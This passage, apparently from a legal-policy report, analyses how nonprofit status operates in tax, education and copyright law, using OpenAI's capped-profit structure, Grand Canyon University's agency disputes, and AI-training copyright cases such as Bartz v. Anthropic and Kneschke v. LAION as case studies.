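A for-profit company's charitable promise counts for little if the nonprofit cannot enforce it. In *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), the IRS revoked the exemption of a nonprofit that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator. The lease required a charity-care policy, but the nonprofit could not hold the operator to a community-benefit standard.

The IRS is more lenient when a joint venture is a small part of a nonprofit's work. In Revenue Ruling 2004-51, a university and a video company each owned half of a venture that gave training seminars to teachers, and each appointed half the directors. The university alone approved the curriculum and instructors, the company chose the locations, and the two split profits in proportion to their investment. The IRS ruled that the venture did not threaten the university's tax exemption because it was an insubstantial part of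 the university's activities. Lawyers are more cautious about ventures that include a whole hospital. The law firm Pillsbury (2014) reported in an article for health lawyers that practitioners now treat majority control of the board as the standard.

### OpenAI's partnership under the test

The hospital cases are the closer comparison for OpenAI. It could not have relied on the ruling about side projects, because by March 2019 most of its staff worked for the partnership and the nonprofit kept only some educational programmes and policy work.

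On paper, OpenAI does well in that comparison. Its nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC, the partnership's general partner and the manager of the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. Fortune (2025) reports that investors had no vote on management. Their contracts opened with a large purple box stating that the mission came first, and the subsidiary's operating agreement included advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. The nonprofit had more control than the successful hospital in the 1998 ruling, where the chain chose two directors.

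The critics' case rests mainly on Microsoft's contracts. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, limited partners had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, changes of structure and distributions to partners. Approval required the consent of partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone.

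Some of these rights are ordinary. Even in the successful hospital venture, both owners had to approve changes to the governing documents. If the *Redlands* charity's veto did not amount to control, Microsoft's did not either. The veto over distributions is harder to defend, because in the successful venture the hospital's own appointees could decide when to pay out profits. Such a veto gives an investor some power over when the charity gets money for its work.

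Microsoft also had influence that did not depend on votes. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had called it important for keeping Microsoft's investment. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights and let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI. In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), the Tax Court refused exemption to a nonprofit that ran self-improvement seminars under contracts with for-profit companies. The companies had no formal power over the nonprofit, but they set its fees and supplied its managers, and the court held that the nonprofit was their instrument. It did not matter that the nonprofit's payments to them were reasonable. The comparison with OpenAI is limited because OpenAI developed its own technology and its nonprofit could dismiss the managers.

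It is less clear whether the investors' returns were reasonable. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that the nonprofit's capped claim was about 2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. But OpenAI valued the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed at $60.8 million, so the nonprofit's claim was 100 times its contribution, while Microsoft's was about seven times its own. Schizer's criticism is therefore strongest if $60.8 million undervalued the research that became ChatGPT. It also leaves out the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps, whose value depended on how likely OpenAI was to exceed them.

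### November 2023 as evidence of control

Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023 was a rare test of whether the nonprofit's powers worked. The board did not consult Microsoft, which learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. A board without legal control could not have acted so independently. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and a Microsoft executive later testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

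The events that followed support the opposite conclusion. By the next evening, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then rejected candidates for the new board in text messages with Altman. Nadella acknowledged this in court, according to Luciano-Adams.

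The messages do not show that Microsoft chose the board alone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, but Summers still joined the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Bret Taylor, who became chair, testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors.

OpenAI's best legal argument is that the control test concerns rights, and the nonprofit lost none of its rights that week. Any employer can face a walkout, and directors who reverse a decision because it would destroy the organisation may be serving its purpose. But the *Redlands* court also looked for informal control, and found no sign that the nonprofit's partners were loyal enough to put charity ahead of their own profits. OpenAI's staff had shown that they were loyal to Altman. The appeals court's doubts about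 St. David's apply here too, since the nonprofit could use its strongest power only at the risk of losing the whole business. The board may also have lacked the information it needed to use its other powers. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

The 2019 structure would probably have passed the formal test, though Microsoft's veto over payouts was its weakest point. The evidence of practical control is much worse for OpenAI, and a court that relied on *est of Hawaii* could have ruled against it. No court decided the question. The jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft.

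### How OpenAI removed the caps

OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not mention the caps. In his May 2025 letter to staff, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI development, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He wrote that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". According to Fortune, he also told reporters that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

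The investors had strong bargaining power because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the change, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025. The caps ended when the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit gave up its capped claim and its right to the excess in exchange for its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

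The table compares the nonprofit's position under the 2023 terms with a plain 26% share. It leaves out the warrant, the annual increases in the caps and the claims of investors who joined after 2023, whose terms are not public.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | At most $6 billion | $26 billion |
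| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The stock is worth more to the charity than the caps were if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if it does extremely well. Two annual increases of 20% would have moved the break-even point from $363 billion to about $525 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, so they expected it to pass even the higher figure. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a fair point about timing, because a share can be sold at any time, while a right to the excess might pay nothing for decades.

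But OpenAI had created the cap for the case of extreme success. Its 2019 announcement predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors. Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant, which pays only if the company grows tenfold by a deadline, gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, even though the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be able to halt a release.

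### Public purpose or price term

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that OpenAI had capped profits through "binding legal commitments" and that everything left over belonged to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit. The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes this testimony, treats the cap as a public commitment about who would own the gains from AGI, and warns that removing the caps could shift enormous wealth from the public to shareholders.

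The terms of the profit cap look more like the price of raising money than evidence of a charitable purpose. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, describes the investors as holding claims to different cash flows from future profits. A bond also limits what its holder can earn, but borrowing money doesn't make a company charitable. OpenAI gave each investor the multiple needed to attract the money, and by 2023 it had agreed to multiples that would rise every year. The cap also gave the nonprofit no say in what OpenAI built or when it released a model.

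Under the tax rules, a profit cap matters mainly as evidence that private benefit is limited, and only if the company could plausibly reach it. A 100-fold cap on a risky young company is weak evidence because very few investments return that much. A cap is stronger evidence if the charity owns everything above it and investors cannot get the cap raised later. OpenAI's nonprofit had the first protection but not the second, because its board could agree to new terms.

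The caps nevertheless had some value by the end. Not For Private Gain cites reports that investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI removing the caps, which they would have been unlikely to do if they expected their returns never to reach the limit.

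## Nonprofit status before other federal agencies: Grand Canyon University

The IRS is only one of the federal agencies that decide whether a nonprofit is genuine. The Education Department applies its own definition when it administers federal student aid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can sue companies that deceive the public but has limited power over nonprofits. All three have examined the same contracts at Grand Canyon University, a Christian university in Phoenix, Arizona, under different tests. From 2019 to 2025, the IRS treated the university as a nonprofit while the Education Department did not.

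### The 2018 separation

The university began as a nonprofit in 1949. In 2004, facing bankruptcy, it sold itself to private investors, and its new owner, Grand Canyon Education (GCE), listed its shares on the stock market four years later. The university's trustees eventually wanted nonprofit status back because they thought for-profit status was a handicap in academia and college sports, and because they wanted to keep tuition low. In 2014 GCE's chief executive, Brian Mueller, registered a new Arizona nonprofit to take over the university.

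The sale closed on 1 July 2018. Judge Daniel Collins (2024) described its three main contracts in *Grand Canyon University v. Cardona*. GCE sold the university to the nonprofit for about $853 million. GCE lent the nonprofit the full price, secured by a first claim on nearly all of the nonprofit's property. The nonprofit hired GCE to provide services for 15 years in return for 60% of the university's adjusted gross revenue.

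The nonprofit could end the services contract after seven years if it gave 18 months' notice. If it chose not to renew at the end of a term, it owed GCE half the fees from roughly the last year. A university with $1 billion in adjusted revenue would pay GCE $600 million a year, and another $300 million to leave at the end of the term.

According to the FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment and Other Relief* (2024), the university could not buy marketing, student counselling or its online teaching platform from anyone but GCE. If it bought other services elsewhere, it still owed GCE the full 60%. GCE also took its share of income from student housing, food, a hotel and the sports arena, though it provided no services for them. Mueller was president of the university as well as GCE's chief executive and chairman, and part of his pay depended on GCE's financial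 results.

The university replied that both sides had gained. Its spokesman told Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, that the university had made a surplus of $78.8 million in its first year as a separate nonprofit. In its lawsuit against the Education Department, Grand Canyon University argued that revenue-sharing contracts are common and that some nonprofit colleges pay as much as 80%. This comparison may make the university's contract look more favourable than it was. According to Grand Canyon Education's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), colleges have typically used such contracts to develop new degree programmes, often online. A college that pays 80% of the revenue from one programme keeps all its other income, whereas GCE's share came out of the whole university's revenue.

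### The IRS

The IRS recognised the new nonprofit as a 501(c)(3) organisation on 9 November 2015, almost three years before the sale closed. The application described the planned deal, but the IRS could not yet know how the two organisations would behave.

Bobby Scott, a Democrat who then chaired the House education committee, later asked the IRS to review the exemption, citing a government investigation that found insiders could take advantage of for-profit colleges that had become nonprofits. In May 2025 the IRS finished a four-year examination and left the exemption in place, according to Grand Canyon University's *IRS reaffirms GCU's 501(c)(3) status, further refuting lawfare aimed at university* (2025). The university told FOX 10 Phoenix that the IRS had reviewed thousands of documents, visited the campus and interviewed officials.

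This is good evidence for the university, because the IRS's rules cover benefits to outsiders as well as insiders. But the IRS published no reasons, so the public can't tell whether it considered 60% a fair price or thought GCE's profits were incidental to the university's teaching.

### The Education Department

For-profit colleges can take part in federal student aid, but on stricter terms than nonprofit colleges. For example, at least 10% of their revenue must come from other sources. Under the Higher Education Act, a college is nonprofit if one or more nonprofit corporations own and operate it and none of its net earnings go to a private shareholder or individual. The Education Department's regulations also require state authorisation and 501(c)(3) status.

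On 6 November 2019 the Department refused to recognise the university as a nonprofit. It accepted that the university had met the state and IRS requirements, but decided to apply the IRS's operational test itself. It found that the deal's primary purpose was to increase shareholder value for GCE. It calculated that GCE would receive about 95% of the university's revenue in fees and loan payments. It also called the university a "captive client" because leaving the contract would be slow and expensive.

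The Department also found that GCE employees dominated the university's board and that GCE ran so many functions that the nonprofit was not really operating the university. It doubted that Mueller could give the university his undivided loyalty. According to Higher Ed Dive, it also alleged that GCE took 60% of tuition and fee revenue for 28% of the work. The university said the Department's calculations were faulty. The Department told the university to stop advertising itself as a nonprofit.

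The university then proposed a revised contract under which GCE would give up control of curriculum and faculty services and take 66.8% of tuition and student fees instead of 60% of adjusted revenue. Those shares are worth the same if tuition and fees make up about 90% of adjusted revenue, so the change might have saved the university very little. The Department refused again on 12 January 2021. Both refusals came during Donald Trump's first term, although The Washington Times (2025) describes the dispute as a Biden administration campaign.

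The university sued. A district court upheld the refusal in 2022, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed on 8 November 2024. Collins, who wrote the opinion, compared the tax code with the Higher Education Act. Both prohibit private inurement, but only the tax code requires an organisation to be "organized and operated exclusively" for exempt purposes, the phrase that the operational test implements. The Department had therefore applied a requirement that Congress left out of the Higher Education Act. It should have asked only whether a nonprofit owned and operated the university and whether any net earnings went to private parties.

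This narrower test favours the university because the university pays GCE's fee as an expense, before it has any net earnings. The fee could still count as inurement if it was inflated and GCE was an insider.

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the Department without deciding whether the university was a nonprofit. It also left open who actually operated the university and whether Mueller's two jobs mattered. The Department granted nonprofit status on 15 December 2025. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Times that it had reviewed the record under the new standard, including new evidence from the university. She did not mention the fee or Mueller's jobs among her reasons.

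### The FTC's power over nonprofits

The FTC sued the university, GCE and Mueller in December 2023. It accused them of misleading students about the cost of doctoral degrees, making illegal telemarketing calls and falsely advertising the university as a nonprofit. Mueller had said in a 2018 interview that the nonprofit label was "a tremendous advantage" and that the university could now recruit in high schools that had previously kept it out.

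Before it could prove deception, the FTC had to show that it had authority to sue the university. The FTC Act covers corporations, which it defines as bodies "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members". Two older cases show how courts apply this definition to nonprofits.

In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), the FTC argued that it had jurisdiction over a blood bank and a hospital association because they took in more money than they spent. An appeals court disagreed, holding that "profit" has its ordinary meaning and that both were true nonprofits. It added that a nonprofit charter alone does not settle the matter.

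In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could act against a nonprofit association of about 19,000 dentists. The association lobbied and advertised for its members, and its subsidiaries offered them insurance and loans on good terms. The Court found that these activities gave substantial economic benefits to members who were in business for profit.

Grand Canyon University's only member was a nonprofit foundation, so the FTC gave up the argument that the university was organised to profit its members. It argued instead that a university set up to enrich insiders and a related company was organised for "its own profit". In *Federal Trade Commission v. Grand Canyon Education, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona rejected this argument on 15 August 2024 and dismissed the university from the case. The judge called the question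 debatable, but reasoned that the word "own" would mean nothing if it covered the profits of founders and officers. Congress had banned private inurement in the tax code and could have put the same rule in the FTC Act.

Other courts have been more willing to let the FTC pursue supposed nonprofits. In 2004, a Maryland judge allowed a case against AmeriDebt, a tax-exempt credit-counselling organisation, to proceed because the FTC alleged that it was for-profit in practice. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, questioned the Arizona ruling in *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules* (2024), pointing out that agency law does sometimes treat an insider's interests as the organisation's own.

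In an amended complaint, the FTC also alleged that the university was making a profit for itself, because it had used its earnings to expand and had reportedly added more than $125 million to its net assets. The judge asked what would stop the FTC from suing any university that did the same, and the FTC's lawyer conceded that nothing would. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Grand Canyon Education Incorporated*, decided on 6 March 2025, the court permanently dismissed the university from the case.

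The claims against GCE and Mueller continued because the FTC clearly has authority over a listed company and its chief executive. The court did not accept IRS recognition as a complete defence. Whether the advertising was deceptive depended on what prospective students took "nonprofit" to mean, which might differ from the legal meaning.

No court answered that question, because the FTC dropped the case on 15 August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*) called the case a "lost cause" that offered consumers little benefit for its cost. They cited the two dismissals, the Ninth Circuit ruling, the IRS's reaffirmation and the Education Department's withdrawal of a $37.7 million fine over the doctoral programmes. These reasons do not show that the label was accurate. The dismissals had removed only the university from the case, the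 Ninth Circuit had decided only which test applied, and the commissioners relied on a university press release for the IRS decision. The FTC dismissed the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again.

### What counted as evidence under each test

All the agencies had the same facts about GCE's fee and Mueller's two jobs, but the tests gave them different weight.

| Test | GCE's fee | Mueller's two jobs | Result |
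|---|---|---|---|
| IRS: 501(c)(3) status | Matters if it is above a fair price or if GCE's benefit is more than incidental | Help show that GCE is an insider and cast doubt on the price | Recognised in 2015, reaffirmed in 2025 |
| Education Department, as corrected by the Ninth Circuit | Matters if it passes net earnings to private parties | May matter to who operates the university | Refused in 2019 and 2021, granted in 2025 |
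| FTC: power to sue the university | Irrelevant, since GCE is not a member | Irrelevant, since Mueller is not a member | University dismissed in 2024 and 2025 |
| FTC: deception claim against GCE and Mueller | Matters if students thought a nonprofit would not make such payments | Matter if students expected independent management | Dropped in 2025 without a ruling |

The university still depends heavily on Grand Canyon Education (GCE), which says it provides the university's marketing, faculty recruitment, class scheduling, accounting and internal audits. Conducting the audits gives GCE a good deal of control over what the university's directors know.

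GCE depends on the university too. About 131,800 of the 136,200 students it served at the end of 2025, or 97%, were at Grand Canyon. The university could use that dependence to bargain for a lower fee, if someone independent of GCE did the bargaining. The 2018 contract limited Mueller's role in overseeing GCE's work, but in 2019 the Education Department did not think this was enough, and he still runs both organisations.

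The most useful evidence would be a comparison of GCE's fee with what other suppliers would have charged for the same work. The Department tried to measure this with its 28% figure, but no court has decided whether the fee was fair.

### A charity that depends on an AI company

An AI lab's charity could depend on its company in much the same way, especially if it has as few staff as the OpenAI Foundation had in 2024. Its directors may have to rely on tests that the company designed and ran to judge whether a new model is safe. A regulator would want to know whether the charity can hire its own experts, what it pays the company for services, and whether its directors also work for the company or own shares in it.

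Grand Canyon's case differs from OpenAI's in who holds control and how money flows. The university had no power over GCE's management, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. The university also paid most of its revenue to GCE, while the Foundation owns part of OpenAI Group and gains when its value rises. The greater danger for the Foundation is therefore that its own directors will hesitate to slow down the business that produces its wealth, rather than that the company will drain its money. None of the agencies had to consider that problem at Grand Canyon, where the dispute was about who benefited from the university's income.

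Jurisdiction would also be less of an obstacle for the FTC in a case against OpenAI. Grand Canyon's students enrolled at the nonprofit, but ChatGPT's customers buy from OpenAI Group, a for-profit corporation that the FTC can sue. The Foundation would probably be outside the FTC's jurisdiction, since under the Arizona ruling a nonprofit does not operate for its "own profit" merely because its assets grow.

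The imaginary lab that overpays its founders' companies for computing more closely resembles Grand Canyon. If the Arizona court was right, the FTC could not sue that lab for calling itself a nonprofit, but it could sue the founders and their companies if they were responsible for the advertising.

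## Copyright law: noncommercial use and nonprofit research

Nonprofits have two possible advantages in copyright law. American judges are more likely to excuse copying if it is noncommercial, and the European Union lets nonprofit research organisations copy works for automated analysis even if the owners object. Both rules matter in AI because developers copy huge numbers of texts and images to train their models.

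### Commercial use in American law

The US fair use doctrine allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors under section 107 of the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. The first factor includes whether the use "is of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes".

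Judges look at the use more than the user, so nonprofits have no automatic advantage, though this wording may suggest one. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation magazine had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed the most important passages. Time magazine then cancelled its agreement to pay for an excerpt and withheld $12,500. The Nation said it was reporting news. The Supreme Court answered that a use can be commercial even if money is not the only motive, and that the question was whether the user stood to profit "without paying the customary price".

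A nonprofit can fail this test without selling anything. In *Worldwide Church of God v. Philadelphia Church of God* (2000), a breakaway church gave away copies of its parent church's copyrighted book. The appeals court found that the breakaway church profited because the book attracted new members, who gave it a tenth of their income. A company's copying, meanwhile, may have little to do with its profits. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court thought the trial judge had put too much weight on Texaco's for-profit status, since its scientists' photocopies of journal articles helped its business only indirectly. Texaco still lost, partly because it could have bought licences for the copies.

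A nonprofit's charitable purpose does little to support a fair use defence when it sells something. The Andy Warhol Foundation, a charity that supports the visual arts, licensed a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 in 2016. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who received nothing. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered only the 2016 licence. It found that the use was commercial and that the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph, as a picture of Prince for a magazine, so the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. It gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make or display the series of Prince portraits. The same picture, owned by the same charity, could therefore be fair use in a museum but not on a magazine cover.

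### Hachette v. Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, scanned printed books and lent out the scans for free. It normally lent no more copies at a time than it and its partner libraries held in print, but it lifted that limit early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Four publishers sued over 127 books.

In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2023), the trial judge held that the Archive's free book lending was commercial. Applying the *Harper & Row* test, the judge found that the lending brought the Archive members, donations and a better reputation among libraries, as well as money through links to a bookseller, Better World Books.

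In 2024, the appeals court disagreed that the lending was commercial. It found the connection between the lending and the money too weak, and reasoned that if soliciting donations made a use commercial, almost everything nonprofits do would be commercial. The Archive still lost because its scans served the same purpose as the originals and, the court concluded, free substitutes would harm the market for the publishers' books and e-books. By then, the Archive had withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending.

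The appeal ruling would help a nonprofit AI lab that gives its models away and is funded by donations, because a court following it would probably treat the lab's copying as noncommercial. A lab that sells subscriptions would not get this help, even if it spent all its profits on charity. Either lab could still lose if its models replaced the works it copied.

### American rulings on AI training

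The 2025 rulings on AI training concerned companies, and the courts easily decided whether their use was commercial. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a startup had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from its competitor Westlaw. The judge found the use commercial and rejected the fair use defence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge treated Meta's training on books as commercial although anyone could download the models free, noting that Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Meta won because its use was highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a new purpose, and because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

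*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) is the best evidence of whether public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters in copyright law. The judge held that training on books and scanning printed books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of more than seven million pirated books was not. His decision depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books and what it did with them, and its PBC status did not help it. The authors who sued had raised that status in their complaint, arguing that downloading books from pirate sites was inconsistent with a public benefit. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

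*Bartz* shows how a court may treat a company that uses a dataset compiled by volunteers and researchers, though none of these cases was against a nonprofit that only compiles datasets. The first pirated books Anthropic downloaded were Books3, a collection that a volunteer had put together and the research collective EleutherAI had included in a free training dataset. The judge treated the download as Anthropic's own copying, and the collection's origin did not make that copying fair.

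The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report that advises on the law but does not bind courts. The Office thought that noncommercial research was likely to be fair use if the resulting model could not reproduce parts of the works. It also thought that commercial use of "vast troves" of copyrighted works to make competing content went beyond fair use, especially if the developer had obtained them illegally. Under this approach, an organisation's nonprofit status does not settle whether its use is commercial. A nonprofit dataset used to train a commercial model falls between noncommercial research and commercial use. The nonprofit has a good argument that its own copying is fair use if it gives the data to everyone, and a weaker one if it compiles the data at a company's request. The company must justify its copying separately.

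### Research organisations in European law

EU law gives much more weight to the kind of organisation that does the copying. Directive 2019/790 required member states to create two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Under article 4, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Under article 3, research organisations and cultural institutions such as museums may copy works to mine them for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out of article 3, and contract terms that exclude it are unenforceable.

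Article 2(1) defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with "a decisive influence" over the organisation must not have preferential access to the research results. Recital 12, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, says that such influence can come from "structural situations", such as the company being a shareholder or member.

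This exclusion is narrow because it requires both influence and preferential access. An institute can still qualify if an AI company pays for most of its work but has no say in how it is run and receives its datasets on the same day as everyone else. It would not qualify if the company were its only member and received every dataset six months early. The wording of the definition does not exclude an institute if the company has only influence or only early access.

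An AI lab organised as a PBC would have difficulty qualifying, since it can pay dividends and its main activity is usually selling AI services. The OpenAI Foundation could try to qualify if it ran its own research institute. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI Group influenced the Foundation, although on paper the Foundation controls OpenAI Group.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading case on the research exception concerns the German association LAION, which held its founding meeting on 7 July 2021 and created its largest dataset, LAION-5B, later that year. LAION started with a list of image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, an American organisation that collects copies of web pages. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its caption, and discarded poor matches. The dataset has 5.85 billion entries, which contain links and captions but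 no images.

One of the downloads was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, who sells his pictures through stock agencies. LAION had copied a watermarked preview from an agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content. Kneschke asked the court to forbid LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

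Kneschke denied that LAION was a genuine research organisation. He said that its statutes committed it only to promoting research, and that commercial companies used its data. He also alleged close ties to AI companies, which appear in the published judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), without the companies' names:

- The founder of one company had said in an interview that it financed the dataset.
- A co-founder of LAION was head of machine learning operations at that company, and another member was a research scientist there.
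- In an online chat in September 2021, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to finish a dataset quickly because an AI company's employee, or the company itself, had provided $5,000. He suggested giving them the data even if it was not yet ready for the public.

LAION acknowledged that the first company had supplied it with computing power early on, but said another institution had done the same. It denied receiving cash from the company or giving it preferential access, and said that neither the company nor its legal representatives were members of the association. It said the people who worked for AI companies were volunteers at LAION and had to earn a living elsewhere. LAION offered its paper on the dataset as evidence of research; other academic works had cited the paper 1,403 times by April 2024.

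The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024. According to Pesch (2025), a law professor who published an English translation with a commentary, the court counted creating the dataset as research because it was a step towards later knowledge and LAION had made the data available to researchers free of charge. The court did not need to decide whether LAION also trained its own models. It also found that LAION's purpose was noncommercial, which depended only on the activity, not on the organisation's structure or funding. The answer might have been different if LAION had made the dataset to develop its own product to sell, but the plaintiff, Kneschke, had not alleged this.

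Kneschke had to prove his allegations about company influence, and he did not. The court held that two members' jobs at a company did not show that it had a decisive influence on LAION's research, and he had not claimed that this company received the data early. The $5,000 chat was some evidence of early access for a different company, though Kneschke had not said whether LAION actually gave it. The court saw no sign that that company controlled LAION, and the staff links he had shown were with other companies.

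This burden of proof makes it difficult for an outsider to challenge a research organisation's independence. The best evidence would be in the organisation's own messages, accounts and contracts, which German courts rarely make a party hand over. LAION did not have to prove its independence, whereas an American charity in a joint venture with investors must show that it has control.

The burden of proof might be different under the directive, which makes freedom from company influence part of the definition of a research organisation. One could therefore expect the organisation to prove it. Germany's section 60d instead lists company influence as an exclusion in a separate sentence, and the court relied on that wording when it put the burden on Kneschke. The directive also requires that a dominant company "cannot" enjoy preferential access, while the German exclusion applies when such a company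 has that access. If the directive's wording means that an opportunity for early access is enough, the chat would be stronger evidence, but Kneschke would still have needed to show a decisive influence.

### The appeal and the Federal Court of Justice

Hamburg's appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court considered creating LAION's dataset to be applied research because the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial use of the dataset made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION.

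The appeal court also held that LAION could rely on the general exception, which the Regional Court had doubted. The agency's ban on automated downloading could count as an opt-out, and Kneschke could rely on it, but an opt-out for online works must be machine-readable. The agency had written its ban in ordinary English, which the Regional Court had been inclined to accept because AI systems can read English. The appeal court found no proof that software could have recognised such a ban in the second half of 2021.

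On this reading, LAION did not need its nonprofit status, since an ordinary company could have made the same copy. The status would matter more for a dataset created today, because a company must respect a valid opt-out and a research organisation does not have to. Many websites have added machine-readable opt-outs, and software is now far better at reading terms of use.

The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were important, heise online's *AI Training* reports. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) describes an argument about whether LAION had done any data mining. Kneschke's lawyer said that mining requires analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example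 of mining because it produced the information that the picture and caption matched.

The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected a referral that would include the research exception. The German court is due to decide on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

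### The data-laundering objection

Critics of datasets like LAION's use the term "data laundering" for an arrangement in which companies support academic or nonprofit groups that copy protected works under rules meant for research. The companies then build commercial products from the results and leave responsibility for the copying with the researchers. Andy Baio, a technology writer, made this argument in *AI Data Laundering* (2022). His main example was Stability AI, which had helped pay for LAION's dataset and used it for its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

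According to a Federal Court of Justice press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal court answered that openness means everyone can use the results, including commercial providers. If commercial use disqualified a dataset, researchers could hardly publish one, because they cannot control who downloads it. Open publication also lets other scientists check the work, and universities and small companies use data they could not afford to collect. In *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, Radeisen and Suilmann expected the 2024 ruling to make it easier for research and industry to work together.

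Even with equal access, a company with thousands of AI chips can do far more with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs than a university department can. The test misses a company that does not need early access because only it can use the data at full scale. Photographers receive nothing from the free release. According to D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV*, the court in 2024 interpreted "scientific purposes" broadly enough to include collecting data that may later train commercial AI.

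The strongest legal reply is that LAION's research exception does not pass to companies that use its dataset, because the dataset contains only links to images. Pesch separates LAION's downloads from developers' downloads, images that a model memorises in training, and copies in the model's output. A company that trains on LAION-5B has to download the images itself and needs its own legal basis to do so. LAION's exception will not help the company if a photographer has validly opted out.

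The company may still have a legal basis. In a case about Google's Gemini models, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wrote on 3 November 2026 that article 4 usually covers AI training. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he excluded developers who take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. Such opinions do not bind the court, but it often follows them. If it follows this one, companies will have less reason to use nonprofits as cover, except to obtain works whose owners have opted out.

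The laundering objection has more force when researchers release a trained model. A university can copy opted-out photographs under article 3, train an image generator on them and publish the generator. A company that downloads it does not need to copy any of the photographs. Pesch argues that a model contains copies of the images it has memorised almost completely, so the photographers who took those images might still have a claim against the company. But if the model learned only general features from a picture, the company gets much of the benefit of the copying without needing the photographer's permission.

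### Copyright status and safety

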